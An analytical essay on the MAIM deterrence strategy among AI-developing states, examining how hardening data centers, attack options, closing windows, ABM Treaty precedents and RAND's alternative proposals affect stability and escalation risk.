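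Strategists often consider deterrence by denial more stable than deterrence by punishment, and less likely to escalate. But if sabotage only delays a project, and delay does not deter a state seeking dominance, rivals must threaten to attack things the state values apart from AI. In Abecassis's view, this turns MAIM from a fairly stable arrangement into a much more dangerous one.

Protecting data centers does not defend against that kind of threat, because a government that can put its chips under a mountain cannot do the same with its ports, factories and cities. If rivals are willing to attack those, hardening the data centers shifts the danger from the AI project to the rest of the country.

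Hidden projects create the same pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when its rival had crossed a line and could be punished for it. He thinks the only way to avoid the circularity would be to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in. He finds no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

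### What could a larger attack hit?

An attacker that cannot disable protected data centers directly has several other targets. Attacks on some of them would slow AI development even if every important chip were underground. These attacks differ greatly in how quickly they would take effect and in how a nuclear-armed victim would probably respond.

#### Power grids

Most data centers draw electricity from the public grid, and the largest transformers can take more than a year to replace. Destroying enough transformers could slow many sites at once, so spreading computing across more data centers would offer less protection. But a state that expected an attack would give its best-protected sites their own generators and fuel. Homes, hospitals and water pumps would then lose power before the AI project did.

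A major attack on the grid would kill civilians on a large scale, and the project might keep running anyway. Such an attack is also much closer than damage to a data center to what American nuclear policy says could justify using nuclear weapons. It would therefore carry a far higher risk of retaliation than the limited sabotage that MAIM's proponents prefer, and the victim's public would probably demand a response.

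#### Chip plants

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Cutting off that supply could cripple a program that needed several more years of growth. But it would not affect chips already installed, so an intelligence recursion lasting a few months could finish on existing hardware.

A Chinese attack on Taiwan's chip plants could bring the United States into a war over the island. Delaney thinks that if that war had already begun, further attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish. An American attack on chip plants in mainland China would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power. Export bans and blockades can also cut supplies, and bans in particular carry a much lower risk of retaliation. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

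#### Researchers and other people

Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers as a possible attack, more severe than sabotaging data centers but less severe than firing missiles at them. Burying or dispersing data centers would not protect researchers outside them. But the killings would do less damage as AI systems took over more of the research, and least to a fully automated project, which is the kind MAIM is mainly meant to prevent. They could also lead the targeted state to kill the attacker's scientists in return.

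#### Targets unrelated to AI

A state could punish its rival for continuing to develop AI by attacking the rival's ships, military bases or industry. It could choose targets that were easy to reach and leave the data centers alone. But it would have to keep hurting its rival until the rival gave in, and a government that believed it was months from dominance would have a strong reason to hold out.

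Delaney mentions sanctions and proxy wars as ways to put pressure on a state without attacking its AI projects. They are much less likely than such attacks to lead to nuclear war, but they are also weak, since a state that expects superintelligence to transform its economy might accept years of lost trade.

#### Nuclear weapons

Mazarr's claim that neither side can hit hundreds of targets applies only to conventional weapons. A nuclear warhead that explodes just below the surface could crush many underground halls too deep for any conventional bomb to reach, and a few warheads could destroy a cluster of sites. The victim would almost certainly consider such an attack the start of a nuclear war.

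The most extreme option on Delaney's list is a high-altitude nuclear burst. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and the electrons emit an intense electromagnetic pulse as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The pulse can damage electronics over a huge area. A slower effect drives strong currents through long power lines and can damage transformers.

Delaney thinks the United States probably could not intercept every warhead if China launched several. His claim that a few explosions would set American AI back by years is hard to check, because nobody has attacked a modern industrial country in this way. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, but most stayed on. Modern electronics are more sensitive than those of 1962, and power grids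 are much larger, so the damage could be far worse today.

Burial would give more protection than dispersal. Rock and metal shielding weaken an electromagnetic pulse, but long cables can carry a surge inside, so a site would need surge protection at every entry point and its own power supply. The best-protected AI project might survive better than the surrounding cities.

An American commander who saw the missiles coming would not know whether the warheads would explode in space or over Washington. The electromagnetic pulse could also disrupt military communications, and the government might fear it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. American missile submarines and shielded command systems would probably survive, so China could not count on avoiding nuclear retaliation.

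The model gives some idea of how desperate an attacker would have to be. If a nuclear burst had a 90 percent chance of stopping the project and an 80 percent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation that cost 10,000, the attack would be worthwhile only if B were more than

(0.8 × 10,000) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 8,900.

The attacker would have to consider its rival's success almost as bad as a nuclear war. Some MAIM supporters might say losing control of a superintelligence would be at least that bad. But a government would have to be nearly certain of this before acting on it, and it would probably try many other things first. Delaney himself thinks China is much less likely to use a tactic the more severe it is.

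### How much risk is enough?

Replying to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as changing a rival's behavior by influencing what it thinks it is risking. By this definition, the threat can work without guaranteeing that the rival's project will fail. MIRI partly agrees, because cautious leaders may give up a project even if it looks worthwhile on average.

In the earlier example, however, protection reduced the chance of losing the project to 18 percent. If success is worth 100 times what the project costs, the expected return is still 82 times the cost, so the risk of losing the project would do little to deter a government. It would have more reason to fear the war that might follow, and its rival would fear that war too.

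Thomas Schelling explained how states can use a danger they share. A government cannot easily persuade anyone that it would start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can take a step that might lead to one by accident or misjudgment, and let its rival decide whether to back down before the next step. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose each step brings a 2 percent risk of a war that the state counts as a loss of 10,000, so the expected loss per step is 200. If B, the value the state places on making its rival give up, is 100, it would never take even one step. If B is 1,000, it would take a step that had more than a 20 percent chance of making its rival give up.

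This is a better defense of MAIM's credibility than the claim that a limited attack will reliably disable a protected project, because it explains how a threat could still work after its direct effect had become doubtful. But five such steps together have about a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, and protection may make more steps necessary by letting the project continue after each one.

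Gradual escalation also serves to show that a state is serious. Delaney thinks this could help China in particular, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A cyberattack would be more convincing than another statement, even if the developer repaired the damage within days.

Graduated steps show a state's resolve, but they do not give it the ability to destroy a buried data center. They also warn the target, which can use the time between steps to move its work or dig deeper. If strong security has made cyberattacks ineffective, a state that needs to do visible damage may have to move quickly to missiles. The threat is most believable when a state has several intermediate measures that still work.

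### Does delay matter in a close race?

Abecassis's argument that delay will not deter a determined state leaves open whether delay is useful in itself. It may be very useful to a rival that is close behind. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was about six months behind the United States. If the leader's progress stops for a months and the follower's for f months, the new lead in months is

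old lead − a + f.

An attack that delayed the United States by six months and China not at all would eliminate a six-month lead. Even a two-month delay would cut that lead by a third. An attack can therefore succeed for the follower without coming close to destroying the project.

If the United States retaliated in kind and each side lost six months, the original American lead would be restored. If China lost nine months and the United States six, China would end up further behind than when it started. China's known data centers are fewer, closer together and easier for American missiles to reach, so it would probably do worse in an exchange of attacks. China therefore has reason to avoid attacks that the United States could trace to it, and to better protect its own sites before attacking.

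Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He suggests that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would then have a reason to accept the delay, and China would not need to keep attacking. But the two countries would have to agree on what to limit and how to check it, which becomes harder once both have buried or scattered their computing.

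### Delaney's estimates

Delaney has put numbers on this kind of confrontation, with China threatening an American project. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence alone. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Together these come to

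0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

These figures are one analyst's judgments, not derived from data. He describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the first two conditions are enough to produce that delay, and the chance that both are met is 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China's attacks delay the United States and the United States then gives way. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that the attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to back down.

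The 25 percent may also leave out some cases where deterrence succeeds. Delaney notes that if the American government expected Chinese attacks to work, it might decide not to race, or at least not visibly. China would then have no need to attack. Deterrence would be at its most effective, but this outcome would not meet his second condition, which requires attacks that cause a delay.

Protection could lower both of the later estimates, since it makes a six-month delay harder to achieve and gives the United States less reason to back down. Suppose that each falls from 60 to 40 percent. The chance that the United States suffers the delay and gives way drops from 25 to 11 percent. The chance that it suffers the delay and carries on anyway is still

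0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 17 percent.

With these numbers, protection more than halves the chance that MAIM stops an American project, and it does not reduce the chance of a confrontation in which neither side gives way.

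## Could rivals stop the hardening before it is finished?

Protection weakens the threat only once it is built, and MAIM's proponents rely on this delay in much of their reply to critics. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fortification sets a state back in the race and reveals hostile intent, and both arguments apply before the work is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that before an underground data center opened, rivals could sabotage its construction or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

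### Is there time to act?

An underground data center would take more than three years to build even on the lower estimate, so the proponents' reply works best if superintelligence is close. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing forecasts. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's first critique of MAIM, does not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s. A state that started digging in 2027 would probably finish too late if Brundage is right, but it might finish in time if Mueller is.

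Rivals would probably notice the digging, but they might not stop it. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, which had not yet enriched any uranium. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its program would be too well protected for Israel to stop. Nobody bombed Fordow until 2025, and by then the United States had to use up to 12 of its largest bunker-busting bombs. Israel had acted sooner against Iraq's Osirak reactor, destroying it before it started up. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, and a state that hesitated to bomb Fordow would hesitate longer to bomb a construction site in either country.

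Covert sabotage is a more realistic way to interfere with construction. A large site employs thousands of workers and takes constant deliveries of concrete, pipes and electrical equipment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union hid listening devices in the structure of a new American embassy in Moscow while Soviet workers were building it. The Americans stopped construction in 1985, and the building did not open until 2000. A state digging under its own mountain would choose its workers more carefully than the Americans did in Moscow, but a rival would still find it easier to plant a device or weaken a cooling pipe before the site was sealed than afterwards.

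But an attack on a half-finished site destroys relatively little of value, because the chips arrive last. By the rough estimate given earlier, the shell might cost less than a tenth as much as a working data center. The attacker mainly gains time, and the builder can start again elsewhere.

Mueller partly supports the claim that fortification slows a project down. He points out that a state pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and that some measures also make its work less efficient. Partial protection may be worth little, because an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. But fortification makes a state fall behind only rivals that spend less on it. If China and the United States both spent a tenth of their AI budgets on concrete and spare equipment, both would slow down, but neither would necessarily fall behind.

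### Threatening an empty cavern

An unsigned comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article goes further than the paper's point about sabotage. The commenter thinks a state could probably keep its rivals' projects vulnerable without a treaty, by threatening to maim any project that tried to build a large underground data center. Other measures, such as limits on how widely states spread their computing, would need both sides to agree.

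Attacking before the hardening is finished moves the red line (the act that triggers an attack) from an intelligence recursion to a construction project. Digging is easier to see than a recursion, and an attack on a half-built site is more likely to succeed than one on a finished site. However, the attacker knows much less about the danger. An empty cavern might one day house a recursion, a bank's records, a military command post or an ordinary cloud service, and its owners may not have decided which.

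The attacker would also find it harder to justify striking a site that will hold no chips for two years. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but Mueller reserves that word for striking before an adversary does. He notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not, and an attack on such a site would clearly be preventive.

### The closing window

Protecting a project can also make a rival attack sooner. While the project is exposed, a worried state can wait to find out whether it is dangerous. Once the state sees that the project will soon be under a mountain, waiting may mean losing the ability to attack at all.

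Suppose, in a two-period example, that a state sees a rival building a data center and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the site will become dangerous. By the second period it will know whether the site is dangerous. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 500 to the state, and stopping a harmless one is worth nothing. In the first period, an attack has a 90 percent chance of success, and the expected harm from retaliation is 60. Those figures stay the same in the second period if the site remains exposed, but if the builders bury it, the chance of success falls to 30 percent and the expected harm rises to 120.

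| | If the site stays exposed | If the site will be buried |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.3 × 0.9 × 500 − 60 = 75 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 500 − 60 = 75 |
| Wait, and attack only if it proves dangerous | 0.3 × (0.9 × 500 − 60) = 117 | 0.3 × (0.3 × 500 − 120) = 9 |

The state does better by waiting if the site stays exposed (117 against 75). If the site will be buried, it does much better by attacking at once (75 against 9), even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. In that case, it would attack whenever it put the chance of danger above about 14 percent.

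Whether a rival attacks depends on the stakes, as in the earlier examples. If stopping a dangerous project were worth only 100, an immediate attack would have a value of −33 and the rival would leave the site alone. The proponents assume the stakes are very high, so on their assumptions a state that starts digging should expect an early attack.

They hope the builder will foresee this and not dig, which is possible and would avoid a fight. But the builder can instead conceal the digging, build faster, or promise severe retaliation, which the commenter calls "effective hardening" and considers plausible but destabilizing. Each of these leaves the rival with less time or less information.

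The builder also cannot easily reassure its rival. Even if it intends to use the cavern for ordinary cloud services and lets inspectors confirm this on the opening day, the same chips could run an intelligence recursion a year later, when the rival could no longer reach them. To be convincing, the builder would have to give its rival a lasting way to inspect or disable the site, which is much of what it was trying to avoid by digging.

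Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize that states are tempted to act while they still can. They mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell's argument in the 1940s for confronting the Soviet Union before it acquired nuclear weapons, and American plans in the 1960s to attack China's nuclear program. The United States did neither. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers knew that a Chinese test was near and decided they would rather let it happen than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

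These cases suggest that a closing window more often leads leaders to discuss an attack than to launch one. The Americans held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but they also expected to be able to deter a nuclear-armed China. A government that thought superintelligence would let a rival decide whether it survived would not expect deterrence to work, and might accept a risk that Johnson refused.

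### Does hardening reveal hostile intent?

How much a state gives away by hardening depends on how many peaceful states would do the same. Suppose that an observer begins with a 20 percent suspicion that a state is planning a bid for dominance. It thinks that 80 percent of states planning such a bid would bury their computing, but only 20 percent of other states would. If it then sees digging, its suspicion should rise to

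(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

That is a large increase, though it still leaves an even chance that the state is harmless.

The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers have given peaceful states such as the UAE a better reason to bury their computing, so burial is now weaker evidence of hostile intent. If 40 percent of peaceful states would bury their computing, an observer who sees a state do so should raise the estimated chance that it is hostile to only 33 percent.

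Dispersal is even weaker evidence of a bid, since companies also spread out to find enough power. If 90 percent of states planning a bid would have widely scattered computing, and so would 70 percent of other states, an observer who saw dispersal should raise the estimated chance of a bid from 20 percent to about 24 percent. A government that treated dispersal as proof of hostility would be wrong about three times in four.

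Hendrycks and Khoja describe a hostile state that has hardened its projects, refused to be transparent, and carried on despite several milder acts of sabotage. Few peaceful governments would do all of this, so the combination would be good evidence of hostile intent, and stronger evidence than digging alone. It is weaker evidence if the sabotage came before the hardening, since any government might fortify its data centers after a foreign power attacked them. Once a state has carried out the lower steps of the escalation ladder, it is harder for it to tell whether its rival is digging out of ambition or fear.

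Mueller, writing about protection in general, adds that most measures for protecting AI give a state little power to attack anyone, and that spare capacity threatens nobody directly. MAIM's proponents could reply that protection is threatening if a state uses it to finish a weapon. That seems right for a project that really is close to superintelligence, but wrong for the many data centers that are not.

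### Building far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states to put their data centers in remote places, so that a maiming attack would not endanger a city. The paper compares this to "city avoidance", the Cold War practice of keeping military targets away from large populations.

Remote siting reduces the harm if deterrence fails, but it also makes an attack more acceptable to the attacker. In the earlier example, an attack on exposed sites was worthwhile if it averted harm of more than 67. If the absence of civilian deaths lowered the expected retaliation from 60 to 45, the attack would be worthwhile above

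45 ÷ 0.9 = 50.

MAIM's proponents can welcome this because it makes the threat more believable, but the data center's owner may not. Mueller observes that a state can strengthen its threat to retaliate by placing valuable targets near civilians, since an attack on them then looks more likely to escalate. The paper advises the opposite, but a state that cared only about preventing an attack might prefer to build near civilians, even though this would endanger its own citizens.

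Cheap land and electricity already draw many companies away from large cities. But a remote site in the mountains is also a good place to dig, so a government that followed the advice to build away from cities could bury its chips there later.

### What the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did

The threats discussed so far are meant to force a rival to stay exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also like states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. Both countries had begun building interceptors, which gave each a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defense.

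Article I of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade each side to defend its whole territory or to build "a base for such a defense". The treaty at first allowed each country two small defended areas, but a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. That area could contain no more than 100 launchers and interceptors, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

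The negotiators had to be very specific. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, they set detailed limits on the number and type of radars and banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. The two countries also agreed that if someone invented a defense based on different physical principles, they would discuss limits on it in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

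Each country used its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, to check the other's compliance, and neither sent inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide anything from them. They took their complaints to the commission.

#### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The most serious dispute is a useful comparison because it concerned a construction site. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar being built in Siberia, north of Mongolia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* gives the size of the radar's transmitter building as almost 500 feet by 300. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar deep inside could also guide interceptors. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory.

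Soviet officials told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in an internal note of December 1986 that it broke the treaty. The United States had raised the matter in the commission in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle the radar until 1989.

American satellites detected the violation years before the radar could work, and MAIM's proponents would expect similarly early detection of a buried data center. The violation was easy to recognize because the rule depended on the radar's location and direction, which a satellite could see. But the two governments then argued for six years, which would be far too long if the disputed building could house an intelligence recursion lasting a few months.

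#### Why did it end?

Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explains that either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that the treaty had put its "supreme interests" at risk. President George W. Bush gave that notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States left on June 13, 2002. He said the treaty prevented the country from developing defenses against missiles launched by terrorists or hostile smaller states.

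The treaty had been losing its purpose for some time. After the Soviet Union collapsed, *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992) called it an obstacle to a missile defense that Washington and Moscow might run together. By agreeing to stay vulnerable to each other, the two countries had also left themselves vulnerable to everyone else.

An agreement to keep AI projects exposed would leave them open to attack by third parties from the start, since a smaller power has already hit data centers. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, no other country had a missile that could threaten both of them in the same way.

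The two countries had also given up little in 1972. Missile defenses were expensive and worked badly, and an attacker could defeat them cheaply by putting several warheads on each missile. The United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, within months of finishing it. Deep rock, by contrast, stops conventional bombs from reaching chips. Because burying chips works at least in part, a government asked not to do it would have more reason to refuse or cheat.

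### What would a ban on protected computing count?

An equivalent treaty for AI would need definitions as precise as those for radars and launchers. The table lists some possible rules and the main problem with each.

| Possible rule | What the parties would measure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No deep burial | Meters of rock or concrete above the chips | Armies already run computers in underground command posts |
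| No scattering | Share of AI chips at declared sites above a minimum size | Small sites can do useful AI research |
| No hidden sites | Chips made and bought, compared with chips found | Smuggling and poor sales records |
| No special air defenses | Interceptors near data centers | The same interceptors protect cities and bases |

A ban on burying data centers looks like the most practical option. Satellite images can show rock being removed from a mountain, and a gigawatt site needs large openings to release heat. The parties could set a maximum depth and allow each country a few small underground sites for military use, as the ABM Treaty allowed one defended area. A country that withdrew on six months' notice would still need years to dig, so its rivals would have a long warning.

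Scattering is much harder to control. Suppose that a country has 10 GW of AI computing and promises to keep it all at large, declared sites. The 100,000 artificial researchers in the earlier example needed about 56 MW, which is

56 ÷ 10,000 = 0.56 percent

of the total, or about 21,000 chips out of 3.7 million. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips to be sure that none of them could run such a group in secret. They would also have little time, because a government that broke the agreement could move 21,000 chips in weeks.

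Inspections can also reveal too much. In their chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look the same and are closely intertwined. An inspector checking what a model was for would need to see its code, its training data and how its owner used it. States accepted nuclear inspectors, they argue, partly because a visit to a power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Their objection applies fully to an agreement about what AI systems do, but much less to one about the depth and location of computing sites, since an inspector can measure a roof without looking at a model. Counting chips falls between the two, because it requires access to the halls but not to the software.

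The commenter who suggested that states might agree to centralize their computing thought they might also disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Disclosing the amount and location looks feasible for large sites, but Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies to disclosing what the computing is doing.

Any agreement would also have to bind private companies, which own most American AI data centers. Mueller warns that deliberately making American AI vulnerable would be physically difficult because there is so much of it, and politically difficult because so many firms own it. Companies also build abroad. The ABM Treaty forbade the parties to deploy their missile defenses in other countries or transfer them to other countries. An AI treaty without such a rule would allow an American developer to rent chips under a mountain in the UAE.

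### Drawing the line earlier

If states cannot reliably detect a recursion or agree on what counts as fortification, they could try to prevent anyone from acquiring the necessary computing. MIRI's David Abecassis recommends this, with the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough chips in data centers to develop frontier AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed an earlier, blunter version in 2023, when he called for an international ban on large training runs and said that its members should be willing to bomb a data center that broke it.

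Chip plants are much easier to watch than AI research. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their factories are enormous, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Observers also don't have to judge how capable a model is or whether its engineers have handed their work to AI. Drawing the line early, at chip production, also largely removes the problem of the closing window, because a cavern without chips is harmless.

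Abecassis acknowledges that the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's other benefits. The same chips run medical research, translation and ordinary business software, so a limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence would slow all of these. Governments would give up gains they can already see to avoid a danger that many of them doubt. MAIM's proponents, by contrast, want to deter only the most dangerous projects and let other AI work continue.

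An early red line is also less credible, because people are less likely to believe that a nuclear power would go to war over something far removed from the danger. Abecassis's line is easier to monitor than an intelligence recursion, but a chip factory is even less obviously a threat than a half-dug cavern. Export controls are more believable, but the United States does not apply such limits to itself.

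A limit on concentrated computing would also be hard to set, since the known AI data centers already draw about 20 GW. Governments would have to set the limit above what exists, which may be too high to prevent much, or persuade companies to switch off equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They would also have to lower it as developers learned to do more with fewer chips, as Yudkowsky proposed for his ban.

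Such a limit could even conflict with MAIM, because it would encourage developers to split their chips among smaller sites linked by fiber. To avoid this, the limit would have to cover all the chips that one project could use together, wherever they were.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a trigger, the inspections that MAIM encourages could support earlier limits with wider safety margins. They and Abecassis disagree mainly about the order of these steps. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to produce inspections, which would then make stricter limits possible. Abecassis thinks the threat is too weak to produce inspections, so he would start with things that outsiders can already count.

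## Would protected AI projects be more stable than vulnerable ones?

MAIM's proponents want states to be able to stop one another's dangerous AI projects. Two 2026 RAND proposals would instead make such projects hard to attack, so that nobody gains much by trying.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium" and offers it as a tentative idea rather than a complete strategy. First, the United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI development. The United States would make this commitment official doctrine, be more open about its plans, and hold back in using new AI capabilities so that China did not expect to be subjugated. Mazarr admits that such promises would achieve little alone because the two countries do not trust each other enough.

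He would therefore also have the United States gather better intelligence about AI programs in China and elsewhere, including early signs of misuse or loss of control. It would keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, since a state that feared it was losing might do something desperate.

The most important part is resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, defend it against physical and cyber attack, and build spare capacity. Mazarr extends the idea to all of society, with safer power and water systems, public training, and preparations for running essential services when some computers are down. According to later RAND work, a country that manages AI accidents well may gain an advantage over its rivals, which would give governments a selfish reason to prepare.

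Mazarr's main argument is that MAIM gets the lesson of mutual assured destruction backwards. In his account, the Cold War superpowers did not go to war with each other because neither could win by striking first, and each kept forces that would survive to retaliate. He wants a state that considers attacking its rival's AI likewise to conclude that it could not get away with it.

### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Their strategy aims to get the United States through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a disaster, whichever country gets there first. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

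Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. The second measure matters because a hardened data center cannot stop a rival's AI-designed missile or cyberweapon. A state that trusted its defenses against such weapons would have less reason to attack the project that might produce them.

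Neither strategy requires anyone to know when a rival is about to start an intelligence recursion, which is an advantage over MAIM. But a state following AGI Rideout would still have to recognize new weapons early enough to counter them.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

A vulnerable missile is dangerous in a crisis because the enemy can remove a threat by destroying it first, and the owner, knowing this, has a reason to fire before losing it. Submarines and hardened silos reduce both incentives because they make the missile harder to destroy, so its owner can wait.

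Exposed data centers create less of this pressure to strike first. If China destroyed every large AI campus in the United States, American missiles and hackers could still attack Chinese data centers, so striking first would not protect China's own project. This would change if either side depended on the same data centers to run its military operations, because an attack on them would then also weaken that side's ability to retaliate.

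The remaining temptation is greatest for the state that is behind. Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Suppose that the leader's project threatens the follower with a loss of 100, while the follower's own project is worth 40 to it. If each destroys the other's project, the follower gains

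100 − 40 = 60,

before counting the cost of a wider war. Protecting the leader's project takes away most of that gain. Mazarr is therefore right that protection can discourage an attack, but it does so through denial, whereas nuclear peace depended on retaliation.

Hardened data centers add little to either country's ability to retaliate, because both already have nuclear and conventional forces that would survive an attack on their AI. Mueller expects those forces to deter any large attack. He is less sure about small or ambiguous attacks, which may be too minor to provoke a serious response. Protection is most useful against these, but Mueller notes that denial works only if attackers lose something by trying. A hacker who can try again with little effort or risk has little reason to stop, even when the odds are poor.

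A deeper problem with the comparison is that a protected AI project can keep improving, whereas a missile in a silo does the same job every year and its survival does not make the other side's missiles useless. If the project eventually produced the inventions that MAIM's proponents fear, it would destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Hardening the project would then have helped to end the balance that Mazarr wants to copy.

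James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same collection, doubts that AI could do this. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks, and other ways to deliver its warheads. Delaney similarly argues that even an exotic plan, such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

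If Fearon is right, states can protect their AI projects without upsetting the nuclear balance, and much of the fear behind MAIM is misplaced. But leaders act on what they believe, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He concedes that the American government can do little about such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

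### How fast would a lead grow?

Mazarr's strategy depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are too complicated for extra intelligence to bring proportional gains. Even where AI helps, people have to test discoveries and manufacture products, so a research advantage may take years to translate into power.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to make a small lead decisive. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong.

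A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the useful output of AI research doubles every d months in both countries, and that the follower is six months behind. The leader's advantage is then

2^(6 ÷ d).

If the leader is six months ahead and output doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI research is 1.4 times as productive as the follower's. The advantage is fourfold if output doubles every three months and 64-fold if it doubles every month. A follower could probably tolerate a 1.4-fold advantage and leave the leader's protected project alone. It would find a 64-fold advantage much harder to accept, even if manufacturing and testing delayed the military results.

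Each strategy fails badly if its assumption is wrong. If AI advances gradually, states that practice MAIM could fight over projects that were never going to be decisive. States that harden everything before a fast recursion could find in the last few months that they cannot stop it. Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold would change the situation, but he reports that Chinese experts do not expect one at present. Most see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

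Mazarr's proposal that countries stay level also needs some cooperation from the leader. If the United States protects its leading AI projects underground while denying China advanced chips, China will still feel behind, even if the Americans sincerely promise not to attack. Resilient Equilibrium might therefore require the United States to give up part of its lead, though Mazarr asks only that it not fall behind.

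### Hard to destroy or hard to see?

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. But a project can be hardened without being opaque, or opaque without being hardened. A state could put its chips under a mountain and disclose the location, or keep them secretly in an ordinary warehouse.

| | Rivals can see the project | Rivals cannot see the project |
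|---|---|---|
| Rivals can disable it | MAIM as its proponents want it; the main danger is an attack made too early or by mistake | A rival that learns of the project from a rumor may attack before checking |
| Rivals cannot disable it | Rivals can check promises but not enforce them | The race that Hendrycks and Khoja fear |

Mazarr's list of protections includes hiding AI infrastructure, which conflicts with his wish for better intelligence, because two countries that hide their computing will know less about each other. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. If she is right about the danger, Resilient Equilibrium would work better with hardening and spare capacity than with concealment.

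MAIM's proponents have a good reply even to a race that is hardened but open. They argue that exposure gives rivals the leverage to demand inspections, and that governments will not hurry to accept inspectors without a strong reason. Suppose that inspections would cost a state 20 in lost secrets and delays, that its project is worth 100, and that its rival has a 30 percent chance of attacking if it refuses. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of success against an exposed project and 30 percent against a protected one, the expected loss from refusing is

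0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 if the project is exposed, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 if it is protected.

The state with the exposed project accepts inspections, and the state with the protected project refuses them. The protected state might still agree if it could inspect its rival in return, but in this example, access to the rival's sites would have to be worth more than 11 to it. A state frightened of its rival's progress might well value access that highly.

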